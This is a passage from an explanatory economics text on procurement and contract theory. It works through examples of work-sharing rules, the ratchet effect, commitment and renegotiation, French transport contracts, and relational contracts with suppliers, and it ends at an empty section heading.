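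In the first procedure, each supplier's share of the work is proportional to its bid raised to the power −α. A large α concentrates the work on the lowest bidder, and an α near zero divides it almost equally. If α = 2 and two suppliers bid their costs for the whole job, $50 and $100, they get 80% and 20% of the work. The job then costs $60, compared with $50 if the cheaper supplier did all of it.

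The buyer's bill rises much more than that. In a second-price auction she would pay $100. Under the sharing rule she pays about $194, because a supplier keeps some of the work however high he bids, and it takes large payments to make honest bids worthwhile. A $200 limit on bids reduces the bill to about $135. A supplier can also win extra work by bidding under several names. If the $100 supplier enters twice, his share rises from 20% to 33%. A public authority can check bidders' identities, which isn't possible on a blockchain that anyone may join.

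Garimidi and colleagues offer two alternatives. In the first, suppliers compete for shares of a fixed reward, which limits the bill and removes the advantage of using several names. A larger reward spreads the work more evenly but raises the cost of doing it. The second uses the same shares as before but pays suppliers in proportion to their bids. It is easier to understand, and a supplier who bids at least his cost can't lose money, though he can still gain by using several names. With 16 suppliers, none more than twice as costly as the cheapest, and α = 4, the work costs at most 40% more than if the cheapest supplier did it all.

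## Repeating the task with the same contractor

A contractor who accepts a low price reveals that his costs are low. If the buyer hires him again, she can use that knowledge to pay him less.

Suppose a buyer needs the same job done twice. It is worth $100 to her each time, and only one contractor can do it. His cost is $20 with probability 3/4 and $60 otherwise, and it stays the same in both rounds. He knows his cost, but she doesn't. Both give the two rounds equal weight.

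In a single round she would offer $20. Only a low-cost contractor accepts that price, so she gains $80 three times out of four, or $60 on average. An offer of $60 would get the job done every time but gain her only $40. If she can commit to offering $20 in both rounds, she expects to gain $120 in total.

To keep that commitment, she may have to turn down a profitable deal. Once a contractor has refused $20, she has reason to think his cost is $60, and she could still gain $40 by offering him $60 in the second round. If she would make that offer, a low-cost contractor may refuse $20 in the hope of getting it.

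Suppose she opens with $24. A low-cost contractor who accepts makes $4 but reveals his cost, so he gets only $20 in the second round. If low-cost contractors always accepted, she would take any refusal as proof of a high cost and offer $60, so a low-cost contractor would do better to refuse and make $40. If they always refused, she would learn nothing from a refusal and would offer $20 in the second round, so they would do better to accept the first offer and make $4. A low-cost contractor must therefore sometimes accept and sometimes refuse.

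Low-cost contractors refuse exactly one time in three. Out of 12 contractors, 9 have low costs and 3 have high costs. If 3 of the low-cost contractors refuse along with all the high-cost ones, a contractor who refuses is equally likely to be either type. Offers of $20 and $60 then both gain the buyer $40 on average, so she is willing to choose between them at random. If she offers $60 after one refusal in ten, refusing is worth $4 on average to a low-cost contractor, the same as accepting.

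Half of all contractors accept the opening price, and she gains $76 from each of them in the first round and $80 in the second. She gains nothing from each of the others in the first round and $40 in the second. Her average total gain per contractor is $98, and it rises to $100 as she lowers the opening price to $20. She would also gain $100 by paying $60 in the first round, which every contractor accepts, and $20 in the second.

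Either way, she gets $20 less than a buyer who can commit. If she opens with $20, nobody receives the difference, because in a quarter of cases a low-cost contractor sits idle in the first round and the $80 gain from the job is lost. If she opens with $60, the job always goes ahead in the first round, but a low-cost contractor makes a profit of $40.

### Committing to the same terms

In *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, Baron and Besanko (1984) study a regulator who can commit to her policy from the start. If the firm's cost never changes, her best policy is to repeat the optimal one-round contract.

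To see why, suppose a two-round plan gained the buyer more than $120 in the example. She could then run a single round by tossing a coin to choose between the plan's first-round and second-round terms. Each kind of contractor would expect half his two-round profit, so he would accept and report as before. The buyer would gain more than $60 on average from a single round, which is impossible.

This kind of commitment requires the principal to ignore what she learns. Laffont and Martimort point out that after the first round, everyone knows whether the contractor has high costs, yet if he does, the principal must keep buying too little from him. A public official may be unable to make such a promise, because the next administration can change the terms.

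### The ratchet effect

A contractor who refuses work to hide his low cost illustrates the *ratchet effect*, in which an agent hides a low cost or high ability because revealing it would worsen his future terms. Factory managers in centrally planned economies held back production for the same reason, because they could expect a higher target the next year if they exceeded the current one.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who can't commit to next year's terms. She pays a factory a bonus for each unit it produces, less a fixed charge. The factory may be weak or strong. A strong factory decides whether to reveal its strength by comparing what it would lose this year by hiding it with what it would gain next year.

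Suppose that producing y units costs a weak factory y²/2 dollars and costs a strong factory half as much. The planner values each unit at $10 and sets the fixed charge so that a weak factory breaks even. With a bonus of $10 per unit, a strong factory would make $50 by producing 20 units. If it produced only 10, as a weak factory would, it would make $25. But if this convinced the planner that the factory was weak, the factory would make another $50 next year instead of nothing. Hiding its strength costs the factory $25 now and gains it $50 later, so it won't reliably reveal that it is strong.

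A higher bonus makes hiding more expensive. At a bonus of $15, a strong factory would give up $56 this year by imitating a weak one, so it reveals itself. Freixas and colleagues prove that, if the cost of hiding rises with the bonus, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as the best bonus in a one-year relationship. But if strong and weak factories are much alike, the planner may prefer not to pay enough to reveal which are strong.

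In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) mention similar behavior outside planned economies, including a report that garment workers at Levi's hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. They prove that when a firm's cost can fall anywhere in a continuous range, as in their model, no first-round scheme can make every firm reveal its cost.

The repair example shows why. The firm's starting cost could be anything from $600 to $700, and the manager could reduce it through effort. Suppose the city needs the repair two years in a row, and the firm's choice in the first year reveals its exact starting cost. In the second year, the city would pay just enough to cover the firm's cost and effort. Now consider a firm with a starting cost of $650.

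1. It could pick the first-year terms meant for a $651 firm. This would cost it almost nothing, because those terms are nearly as good for it as its own.
2. In the second year, the city would pay it as a $651 firm, and it would make a profit of about $1.
3. To prevent this, the city would have to pay the $650 firm about a dollar more in the first year.
4. But then a $651 firm could claim to start at $650, take the extra dollar and quit before the second year.

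The city can't deter both lies. Laffont and Tirole show that if starting costs are close together, the city's best scheme either sets nearly every firm the same cost target or is much more complicated, with very different firms still choosing the same target. With a single target, the least efficient firms may work harder than they should, while efficient firms meet it easily.

The city might instead sort firms into a few groups, each with its own target. If it gives the two years equal weight, the targets in this example must be at least $100 apart. That is as much as a fully motivated manager would save, so the city can't distinguish finely between firms.

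### Contracts that both sides can rewrite

So far, the buyer who can't commit has offered terms for one round at a time. She could also sign a contract for several rounds that a court will enforce unless both sides agree to change it. Hart and Tirole (1988) compare the two arrangements in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* for a seller whose customer has a private valuation, which is the same problem with the roles reversed. In lecture notes on their model with the same title, Liang ranks the seller's profit as highest with full commitment, lower with a long-term contract that the parties can renegotiate, and lowest with a series of short-term contracts.

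In the $100 example with two equally weighted rounds, the renegotiable contract does no better than short-term ones. With three rounds, each counting 90% as much as the one before, the renegotiable contract gives the buyer $128.40, compared with $126.40 from short-term contracts and $162.60 from full commitment.

A low-cost contractor who pretended to have a high cost in the first round could hope for $60 in each of the next two. He will therefore reveal his low cost only for a profit worth $68.40. With a long-term contract, the buyer can spread this profit over all three rounds. With one-round contracts, she would have to pay it all in the first round, by setting a price of $88.40. A high-cost contractor would then also take the job, make $28.40 and leave.

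*Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1987) suggests a remedy that requires only partial commitment. The firm agrees not to quit as long as the regulator's later terms would let it earn a nonnegative profit if it had told the truth about its cost. In the three-round example, a high-cost contractor who took the $88.40 would have to work twice more for $20. He would lose $68.40 on those jobs, more than he had gained, so he wouldn't pretend to have a low cost. The paper gives an example in which both the regulator and the firm prefer this arrangement to a policy that is feasible without commitment.

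The freedom to rewrite a contract does harm even though both sides must agree to the change. Dewatripont and Maskin, in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, explain that if a later change were good for the parties from the outset, they could have written it into the original contract. Renegotiation adds only the temptation to make changes that don't look attractive until the contractor has revealed his cost.

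The office manager who bought repair work by the hour faces this temptation. Her contractor's hourly cost was equally likely to be $20 or $40, and her best menu offered 80 hours to a low-cost contractor and 40 to a high-cost one. As with the landlord's six-stairwell deal, both sides would gain from later extending the 40-hour deal to the efficient 60 hours. A low-cost contractor who expects this extension is more tempted to take the 40-hour deal. The table shows the manager's choices when she needs the work twice and gives both rounds equal weight.

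| What she does | High-cost hours, round 1 | High-cost hours, round 2 | Low-cost contractor's total profit | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the same menu twice | 40 | 40 | $1,600 | $4,000 |
| Learns his cost at once and allows for the later extension | 40 | 60 | $2,000 | $3,900 |
| Starts with the same 60-hour deal for everyone | 60 | 40 | $2,000 | $3,800 |

She loses $100 here because she cannot rule out renegotiation. If the second round counted for more, she would want to protect its terms by learning less about the contractor's costs in the first. When the second round counts twice as much, the second and third plans each gain her $5,800. She can then gain slightly more, about $5,818, if a low-cost contractor reveals himself about 40% of the time and otherwise takes the deal meant for a high-cost one.

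Laffont and Martimort find that partial revelation of this kind is generally best. As long as the buyer suspects that some contractors on the small deal have low costs, she has her own reasons to keep it small, and this partly substitutes for a commitment to do so.

### When costs change between rounds

Suppose the contractor in the $100 example gets a new cost each round, with the same odds, and signs a contract for both rounds when he knows only the first cost. The buyer can still offer $20 in the first round and gain $60 on average. She can also sell him, in advance, the right to do the second job and be paid $60 for it. He will use this right whatever his second cost is, and it is worth $30 to him on average. If she charges him $30 for the right, he gains nothing on average from his second-round information. The second job always goes ahead and gains her $70, so her total is $130 on average,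 compared with $120 when the cost never changes.

The contractor can earn a rent only from what he already knows when he signs, as with the landlord's flat $700. According to Laffont and Tirole's summary of Baron and Besanko's result for newly drawn costs, all the inefficiency occurs in the first round.

Most costs are neither fixed nor drawn afresh each time. A firm's equipment lasts for years, while the price of its materials can change from month to month. Baron and Besanko's regulator therefore uses a measure of how informative one period's cost is about later ones. For the office manager, write a for the chance of a low cost next time if the contractor's cost is low now, b for that chance if it is high now, and ν for the chance that it is low at the start. If she can commit and he can bear a loss in either round, the hours q that she buys in the second round from a contractor with high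 costs in both rounds satisfy

S′(q) = c_H + [ν/(1 − ν)] × [(a − b)/(1 − b)] × (c_H − c_L)

This is the one-round rule multiplied by an extra factor, (a − b)/(1 − b). The factor is 1 if costs never change, which gives the one-round result of 40 hours. It is 0 if the current cost doesn't help predict the next one, which gives the efficient 60 hours.

The result depends on the contractor accepting an early loss in return for a later profit. In the first example, if he can't pay $30 in advance, the buyer does best to offer $20 each time, and her gain falls back to $120. She also can't fix the second price at his average cost of $30, because he would refuse the job if his cost turned out to be $60.

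Even an unreliable court can help. Suppose it catches half of the contractors who walk away, makes them do the job and fines them $30. A contractor with a cost of $60 loses $30 if he honors the contract. If he walks away, he has an even chance of losing $60, so he loses $30 on average and gains nothing by leaving. Laffont and Martimort show that the possibility of enforcement can improve the terms of a contract in this way even if the parties never go to court.

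If the contractor must at least break even in every round, the buyer can still use the second round to reward honesty in the first. She lets a contractor who reports a low cost do the efficient amount of work next time, even if his cost has risen, which is profitable for him if his cost stays low. To discourage him from reporting a high cost, she offers much smaller deals to those who do. The table applies Laffont and Martimort's formula for this case to the office manager and compares it with the rule above.

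| Chance that the cost stays the same | Second-round hours if he can bear a loss | Second-round hours if he must always break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 20 |
| 80% | 45 | 35 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 |

The figures are for a contractor with high costs in both rounds. When costs never change, the two rules give the same result, because she can repeat the one-round menu without asking him to take a loss.

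### Spreading a reward over several rounds

Repetition can also reduce the cost of motivating an agent who dislikes risk. The salesman with savings valued an income of w dollars at √w, and the publisher had to pay him an average of $148 per visit. Paying him the same way for two visits would cost her $296 on average.

She can save $2 by spreading the reward for a sale on the first visit over both visits. If he makes that sale, she pays him a little more for each visit, and if he fails, a little less. The total difference still gives him a reason to prepare, but his income varies less with each result. Her average cost is $145 for the first visit and $149 for the second. Laffont and Martimort show that if the relationship continues forever, the cost of motivating the agent falls towards the first-best level as both sides become more patient.

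This scheme, too, fails if the agent can leave whenever he likes. After a failed first visit, the salesman expects the second to be worth 8 on his scale after subtracting his effort. His other job would give him 10, so he would quit unless the publisher reduced the punishment for failure. He could also interfere with the plan by saving part of his pay, because then she would no longer control how much he can spend after each result.

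### Competition in the laboratory

Whether an agent benefits from hiding his ability depends on how his reputation affects his other options. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm's other options are equally good whatever it has revealed, so it may try to appear less able. Laffont and Tirole contrast this with a model by Holmström in which rival employers bid for a manager according to his past results, so he tries to prove that he is able.

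*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested this idea in the laboratory. In its model, workers on performance pay know something about their own situation that firms don't, and firms can change the terms after seeing how much the workers produce. As predicted, the experiment produced substantial ratchet effects without competition, and competition nearly eliminated them.

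The finding suggests that the ratchet effect is most serious when only one buyer needs a particular skill. A worker who has shown that he is productive can refuse a pay cut if another firm would hire him on better terms. A company that has built a town's tram network can't refuse worse terms as easily, because it can't move the network to another town. An experiment can't show how often real employers cut pay after a good result, because the experimenters set the rules of the relationship.

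### Renegotiated contracts in French cities

Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort (2012), in *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation*, looked for the effects of limited commitment in French city transport. They studied 136 contracts between local authorities and private operators in 49 networks from 1987 to 2001. A 1993 law required the authorities to invite new bids every five years, but most received only one bid, from the operator already running the service, and renegotiated with it. Only two new operators appeared during the period.

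Each contract paid the operator either a fixed price or its actual costs (cost-plus). Operators switched contract type 20 times, 17 of them from cost-plus to fixed price. Gagnepain and colleagues found that subsidies under a fixed price were 40.9% higher if the previous contract had been cost-plus, after controlling for the number of vehicles, the size of the network, local politics and persistent differences between operators.

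Their model of renegotiation accounts for both patterns. The most efficient operators choose a fixed price at once. An operator that chooses cost-plus reveals that it is less efficient. The authority then gains by offering it a larger subsidy to accept a fixed price, because the operator will start cutting its costs. Under full commitment, no operator would switch this way. With separate short-term contracts, an operator that had accepted a fixed price would get a smaller subsidy next time, which Gagnepain and colleagues did not observe.

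They also considered whether operators gained bargaining power over time. If so, subsidies should have kept rising in the fixed-price contracts that followed a cost-plus contract, but subsidies showed no significant trend. But the authorities did not assign contracts at random, so the higher subsidies could still reflect other differences between the networks that switched and those that didn't.

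Gagnepain and colleagues then used their estimates to calculate the effect of full commitment on an average network among those with right-wing local governments and repeated fixed-price contracts. The operator's profit would rise by about €8.2 million, or 11.5%. The cost to taxpayers, including the harm done by raising taxes, would rise by about €8 million, or 22.4%. So commitment would mainly move money from taxpayers to operators, which helps explain why operators campaign for longer contracts.

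In the earlier examples, a low-cost contractor made less profit when the buyer could commit. Here the operator makes more when the authority can commit, because an authority that can't commit keeps the subsidy for an immediate fixed price low. The low subsidy encourages moderately efficient operators to start on cost-plus and wait for the later offer. The more operators are waiting, the more it would cost the authority to increase that offer again, so it is less tempted to do so. An authority with full commitment wouldn't need to hold down the first subsidy.

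The calculation uses the data to estimate the size of the benefit from commitment, but it can't test whether commitment is beneficial, because an authority in the model can always commit to the terms it would have reached by renegotiating. Gagnepain and colleagues also leave out any effect on competition, and they warn that longer contracts might make it harder for new operators to enter.

In a separate simulation with fewer observations, Gagnepain and colleagues compared all three arrangements. Renegotiable contracts did €0.53 million worse than full commitment for an average network, and short-term contracts did €1.26 million worse. These figures are less reliable than the main estimates. To make the short-term model produce the contract patterns in the data, they had to assume that the first period mattered more than the second, whereas their main estimates implied the opposite.

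## Rewarding suppliers with future work

Every contract so far has paid for something that a court could verify, but often that isn't possible. Suppose a café owner orders one cake a week. A good cake is worth $20 to her and a bad one is worth nothing. If the baker takes care, which costs him $2 in extra work, the cake is good 80% of the time, compared with 40% if he doesn't. As in the publisher example, he will take care only if a good cake leaves him at least $5 better off than a bad one. He and the owner can both taste the difference, but neither could prove it to a judge. If she promises him a bonus for a good cake, she can sell the cake, tell him it was bad and keep the bonus.

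She may pay anyway, because she wants another cake next week. A *relational contract* is an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value the future relationship, with no court to enforce it. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (Watson, 2021) traces the term to legal scholars such as Macaulay and Macneil, who noticed how often long-term partners rely on each other rather than on the courts. Economists began to model relational contracts with payments around 1980. In some of the earliest models, customers pay more than the competitive price, and the firm keeps up its quality to avoid losing them.

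Jonathan Levin's 2003 model shows how much a promise of this kind can support: no reward can exceed what the relationship is still worth. Write δ for the *discount factor*, the value today of a dollar next week, which also allows for the chance that there is no next week. A carefully baked cake gains the owner and the baker $14 between them on average, so all their future cakes together are worth 14δ/(1 − δ) today. If either one breaks a promise, they stop dealing and lose this sum. The owner will therefore pay a bonus only up to her share of it. The baker, who unlike the first salesman has savings, will pay a fine for a bad cake only up to his share. The bonus and the fine have to add up to $5, so they need

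14δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5

This holds if δ is at least 0.263.

The threat has to be a complete break. Even carelessly made cakes are worth $8 a week on average, so two people who have fallen out might still prefer to keep trading them. If both expect to do that, a broken promise costs them only $6 a week, and δ has to be at least 0.455 for the promise to hold.

### Suppliers who see only their own dealings

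*The Allocation of Future Business* (Andrews and Barron, 2016) studies a buyer who has several suppliers and needs only one of them in each period.

1. Everyone learns how productive each supplier is this time. One baker's oven may be out of order, for example.
2. The buyer publicly picks a supplier.
3. She and each supplier can make advance payments to each other, which nobody else sees.
4. The chosen supplier accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he decides in secret whether to make an effort.
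5. He and the buyer see the result, and the other suppliers don't.
6. The buyer and each supplier settle any bonus or fine, again in private.

Suppose the café owner has two bakers and cheats one out of his bonus. That baker stops working for her, but the other never hears about it and carries on. She loses only the gain from the first baker's future cakes, so she won't pay him a bonus larger than that. The surplus that each supplier will produce therefore limits his reward.

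If the owner divides her orders evenly among N bakers, each of them will produce one Nth of the total. Write V for the average surplus per period when everyone works hard, c for the cost of effort, and p₁ and p₀ for the chances of success with and without it. The lowest discount factor that gets effort from everyone solves

[(1 − δ)/δ] × c/(p₁ − p₀) = V/N

The left-hand side is the surplus per period that a supplier must expect to produce for the promised reward to be credible. With the café's figures, V is 14 and c/(p₁ − p₀) is 5. Two bakers work hard if δ is at least 0.417. With five bakers the threshold rises to 0.641, because each bakes only one cake in five and the owner has little to lose by cheating any one of them.

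An extra supplier reduces how much future work the buyer can promise each of the others, whereas an extra bidder in an auction helped her by lowering the price. This comparison holds V fixed, but if suppliers' productivity varies a lot, a longer list gives the buyer a better choice each time, and the larger surplus partly offsets the smaller promise to each supplier.

The dilution occurs because no baker can see how the owner treats the others. If the bakers saw this, they could all walk out when she cheated one of them. She would then lose the full $14 a week, and a δ of 0.263 would be enough for any number of bakers. Andrews and Barron note that if suppliers could pay one another, they could use the payments to pass on news, and the buyer would typically have no reason to base her choices on the past. Their theory therefore fits isolated suppliers better than members of a close-knit trade.

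### The recent-success rule

The buyer can make larger promises by choosing which suppliers get her orders. Under Andrews and Barron's Favored Supplier Allocation, she looks each period at the suppliers who are currently the most productive and picks the one whose last success is the most recent. If none of them has ever succeeded, she picks one at random.

Suppose that both bakers are able to bake in 80% of weeks, and that in the remaining weeks only one is, equally often each. A baker who has just made a good cake gets next week's order with a probability of 90%, instead of 50% if the owner picks at random. He loses his place at the top only if he is unable to bake and the other baker makes a good cake, which happens in 8% of weeks. From Andrews and Barron's equations, the surplus he can expect to produce, averaged over future weeks with later ones counting for less, is

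7 + 5.6(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.84δ)

At a δ of 0.29, this comes to $12.26 of the $14 weekly total. All his future cakes are then worth just over $5 today, enough to make him take care. Under even sharing, they would be worth only $2.86.

The next table gives the lowest δ that gets effort from every baker. It assumes that all the bakers are able in 80% of weeks and that only one is able in the other weeks, with each baker equally likely to be that one.

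| Bakers | Orders shared evenly | Recent-success rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.641 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 0.781 | 0.317 |

Under the recent-success rule, adding bakers barely weakens the promise, because the owner concentrates her future orders on whoever has just earned a reward.

A café that orders every week easily meets all these thresholds, since a dollar next week is worth nearly a dollar now. The thresholds matter more when orders are rare. If a carmaker chooses a supplier for a component once every five years and the interest rate is 10% a year, δ is about 0.62. With the figures in the table, the carmaker could motivate five suppliers under the recent-success rule but not by sharing the work evenly.

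The most recent success should count, rather than the number of successes, because bakers discount future orders by how long they have to wait for them. An order placed today can add to the reward for an earlier good cake, since the baker could anticipate the order when he baked it, but the addition shrinks with the wait. At a δ of 0.5, an order worth $14 today added $7 to the reward of a baker whose last success was a week ago, but only about a cent if his last success was ten weeks ago.

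This argument is incomplete, because the two bakers know different things and may disagree about how likely today's order was. Andrews and Barron's proof avoids this problem by tracking how much future business the buyer owes each supplier. A supplier's first success creates a debt, which later orders reduce. Whatever remains grows over time, because the supplier values later business less than earlier business. If δ is too low for the recent-success rule to work, these debts grow without limit. Andrews and Barron show that at least one supplier's debt would then also grow without limit under any other rule that always uses the best supplier and gets full effort. So when their rule fails, no rule can reach the first-best.

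This last result holds only if the possible levels of productivity are not too far apart. The rule also requires less patience than sharing evenly does, whether or not this condition is met.

### Why the rule forgives failures

A baker at the top of the list keeps his place, however many bad cakes he makes, until another baker gets an order and makes a good one. The owner can still motivate him by fining him for a bad cake, and she can make the fine as large as everything he still expects to earn from her. After paying it he is no better off than if he had quit, so taking away his orders as well would not punish him any further.

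One set of payments that works at a δ of 0.29 has the owner pay the top baker $17 in advance each week. If the cake is bad, he pays her back $5, which is the value of all his future orders. If it is good, he keeps the whole sum, which leaves him $5 better off. He stays at the top either way. The owner breaks even each week, since she takes in an average of $16 from sales and $1 in fines. She collects her profit at the start, when each baker pays her for a place on the list.

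Future orders limit how large a reward the buyer can credibly promise a baker. She can raise that limit by giving more orders to a baker who has succeeded, but she gains nothing by taking orders away from one who has failed.

The suppliers must therefore be able to pay. Literal fines and entry fees may be uncommon, but Andrews and Barron point to substitutes. A supplier may accept an unprofitable routine contract in the hope of better ones later, which amounts to a fee for staying on the list. They also cite a study by Liker and Choi of companies such as Honda, which respond to poor performance with intense scrutiny, extra shifts and expedited deliveries, all at the supplier's expense, rather than withdrawing business immediately.

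The payments also leave the buyer indifferent about which baker she picks, so she is willing to follow the rule. But if she had even a slight private preference for one baker, she would pick him instead.

Two further assumptions are important. The first is that suppliers sometimes tie for the highest productivity. Otherwise efficiency alone would determine every choice, and the past couldn't affect it. Andrews and Barron defend this assumption by noting that buyers find it hard to measure all of a supplier's costs and strengths, so several suppliers may look equally good. Each supplier must also sometimes be the single most productive one, or the buyer could drop some of them. The second assumption is that all suppliers have the same chances of being productive in the long run. A supplier who was usually better than the rest would get most of the orders anyway.

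### Loyalty and better newcomers

The recent-success rule rewards past suppliers without shutting out newcomers who would do the job better, as long as the buyer is patient enough to achieve the first-best. Past success only breaks ties, so a newcomer who is more productive than everyone else this week gets this week's order.

A newcomer who is only as good as the others has to wait. In the example with five bakers, one who has never made a good cake gets an order in only 4% of weeks once the others have all succeeded. He then waits about 31 weeks on average for his first success, which moves him straight to the top. Andrews and Barron take the list of suppliers as given, so their model doesn't show how many newcomers would give up during the wait.

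The objection has more force when the buyer is less patient or has less business to offer. *Policies in Relational Contracts* (Barron and Powell, 2015) shows that she may then deliberately pass over the better supplier. Suppose two bakers each make a trial cake, and the owner will deal with only one of them afterward. A good cake from the first baker is worth $20 and one from the second is worth $18. Assume for simplicity that a careless cake is never good, so a reward worth $2.50 is enough to make a baker take care. At a δ of 0.6, future dealings are worth $21 with the first baker and $18.60 with the second.

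If the owner is sure to choose the first baker, she has no future with the second. The second baker knows that she won't pay him any bonus she promises, so he takes no care over his trial cake. If she instead chooses the second baker when his trial cake is good and the first baker's is bad, a good cake gives him a 20% chance of a future worth $18.60. This supports an average reward of $3.72, which is more than he needs. The owner ends up with the less productive baker 16% of the time, which costs her 38 cents on average, but the second baker's careful trial cake is worth $12.40 on average after the cost of his effort.

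Choosing the second baker is a mistake once the trial is over, since the first would then do better. But the owner couldn't have motivated him without the prospect of that mistake. Barron and Powell find that the best relational contracts regularly include such biased decisions, unless the agents already make full effort or make none. A growing firm may likewise be slow to hire after demand rises, so that its early employees remain hard to replace and can trust its promises. As in Andrews and Barron's model, the bias disappears if each agent can see how the principal treats the others.

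### Suppliers without cash

A buyer has a different reason to be loyal when suppliers can't pay fines or entry fees. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty* (Board, 2011), the principal invests in one agent each period, at a cost that varies from agent to agent. The chosen agent then decides whether to repay her or keep the proceeds. He has no money to leave as a deposit, so he repays her only if he expects enough profit from dealing with her again.

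The principal has to promise this profit once to each agent she starts to deal with, so it works like a fixed cost of starting a relationship. Suppose a newcomer would need the prospect of $30 in future profit to stay honest, and he could do this week's job for $10 less than her usual supplier. She has already promised the usual supplier his profit, and giving him this week's job helps her keep that promise. If the newcomer's advantage is unlikely to last, she does better to stay with her usual supplier.

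In the best contract, Board's principal divides the agents into insiders and outsiders. She chooses efficiently among the insiders and is biased against the outsiders, even when one of them would be cheaper. If she is patient enough, she has no reason to break this contract, so it doesn't need a court to enforce it.

The two theories make different predictions about a buyer who *can* commit. In Andrews and Barron's model, a buyer with an enforceable contract would ignore her history with the bakers. She would charge the baker $2 for each order, pay him $5 for each good cake and choose any of the most able bakers. Board's buyer would still favor insiders, because a binding contract doesn't give her suppliers any cash. If a public buyer with enforceable contracts keeps returning to the same small firms, Board's theory is the more plausible explanation.

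### When the work itself is the reward

Sometimes the principal can't use money. For example, a newspaper editor has two reporters on fixed salaries and gives one of them the lead story each week. Each reporter knows whether he is qualified for this week's story, for instance whether he has the right contacts, but wants it either way. The editor can choose only among those who apply.

de Clippel, Eliaz and colleagues (2021), in *On selecting the right agent*, found a simple rule for this problem. One reporter is the favorite, and he applies only when he is qualified. The other is the *last resort*, and he always applies. The editor picks the favorite whenever he applies. If the favorite does a bad job, the two reporters swap roles, but nothing changes when either of them does well or when the last resort does badly. A qualified reporter then gets the story every week in which there is one.

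Suppose each reporter is qualified 90% of the time, and that a qualified reporter does a good job 80% of the time and an unqualified one 40%. The favorite gets nine stories in ten. If he applies when he isn't qualified, he gains one story now but has a 60% chance of losing his position. De Clippel and colleagues work out when this deters him. Write θ for the chance that a reporter is qualified, and α and β for the chances of a good job from a qualified and an unqualified reporter. The rule works if and only if

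δ ≥ 1/[β + 2θ(α − β)]

Here δ must be at least 0.893. At that value, losing his position is as bad for the favorite as losing 1.67 stories, so a 60% chance of losing it exactly offsets the one story he would gain.

De Clippel and colleagues prove that with two agents, no other rule reaches the first-best when this one fails. In the example, the rule fails at any level of patience if reporters are qualified 75% of the time or less. The last resort gets a story only when the favorite isn't qualified, so being the last resort is a weak punishment if that happens often.

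The rule also gives the editor the best choice each week, so she doesn't need to be patient. If the favorite applies, she can infer that he is qualified, and if he doesn't, the last resort is better than nobody. No one has to remember more than who failed last.

This rule responds to failure, whereas Andrews and Barron's responds to success. The rules differ because the café owner can fine a baker for a bad cake, so she can save her orders for rewarding good ones. The editor can't impose fines, so she can punish a reporter only by giving him less work. Andrews and Barron's rule is therefore a weaker reason to forgive failures when a buyer's suppliers are too poor to pay fines.

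The editor still has to forgive an agent suspected of a false claim eventually. An earlier version of the paper, *On Selecting the Right Agent* (Eliaz, Rozen and colleagues, 2019), explains that never choosing him again would be inefficient, because he will sometimes be the only qualified agent. The next favorite will also fail sooner or later, and then the suspect returns to favor.

Adding agents also makes this scheme harder to sustain. With three or more reporters, de Clippel and colleagues keep one as the last resort and let the editor choose at random among the favorites who apply. Each favorite gets a smaller share of the stories and has less to lose. If the chance of a good job is 80% from a qualified reporter and 40% from an unqualified one, this version fails however patient the reporters are. With five reporters who are qualified 90% of the time, it works at a δ of 0.86 if the results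 are much more revealing, with chances of 95% and 10%.

The editor could instead rank the reporters and give the story to the highest-ranked applicant. If a reporter who fails drops to the bottom of the ranking, this does no better than choosing at random among the favorites. The reporters in the middle have less to lose than the one at the top, so they are the hardest to keep honest. But moving a reporter who fails down just one place works in some cases where random choice doesn't. For three or more agents, de Clippel and colleagues do not settle whether any single rule is always best.

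The results also depend on an unqualified agent being better than none. If an unqualified reporter would do more harm than good on average, the editor would want both reporters to apply only when qualified. But Eliaz and colleagues show that two equally able reporters who don't randomize will never both do so.

### A labor market in the laboratory

In an experiment published in 2004, Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr tested whether the prospect of future work can replace enforcement by a court. They recruited 238 students in Zurich for 14 sessions. In each session, 7 students played firms and 10 played workers for 15 rounds. A firm offered a wage between 1 and 100 and asked for an effort level from 1 to 10. It could make the offer to all workers or privately to one. Each firm could hire only one worker per round, so at least three workers were always unemployed. A firm earned ten times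 its worker's effort minus the wage. A worker earned the wage minus the cost of effort, or 5 points if unemployed.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, the worker had to supply the effort he had agreed to. In the second, he could choose any effort after receiving the wage, but everyone kept the same identification number, so a firm could rehire a worker who had served it well. In the third, he could also choose any effort, but the numbers changed at random every round, so no firm could recognize a worker it had hired before.

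If everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too, workers would make only the minimum effort in both the second and third versions. No worker would do more than the minimum in round 15, the last round, because there would be no future work to lose. Firms would therefore offer low wages in that round however workers had behaved before. Workers would then have no reason to do more in round 14 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the experiment, however, firms and workers who could recognize each other formed lasting relationships, which led workers to make high effort. One explanation is that some workers respond to a fair wage with fair effort even in the last round. Selfish workers then gain by imitating them in earlier rounds, because firms rehire workers who seem fair.

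Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) reversed the numbers of firms and workers in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, so that 10 firms competed for 7 workers and no worker had to fear unemployment. Firms were as likely as before to offer a good worker another contract, but workers more often turned the offer down and moved to another firm. Long relationships became rarer, yet average effort was almost the same. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the higher wages firms had to offer, which workers responded to with more effort even outside lasting relationships.

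Effort in the second version was still clearly higher than when firms couldn't recognize workers, so the prospect of being rehired mattered in both markets. But the 2011 result shows that future work isn't the only motive, and the models of Levin, Board, and Andrews and Barron leave out gratitude for a good wage. Not all groups behave this way. In similar games with students in Ghana, employers seldom cut a worker's wage after low effort and earned nothing on average.

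None of these sessions tested the recent-success rule. Firms paid a fixed wage in advance and couldn't fine anyone, so they were more like the newspaper editor than the café owner.

### Buyers who keep score

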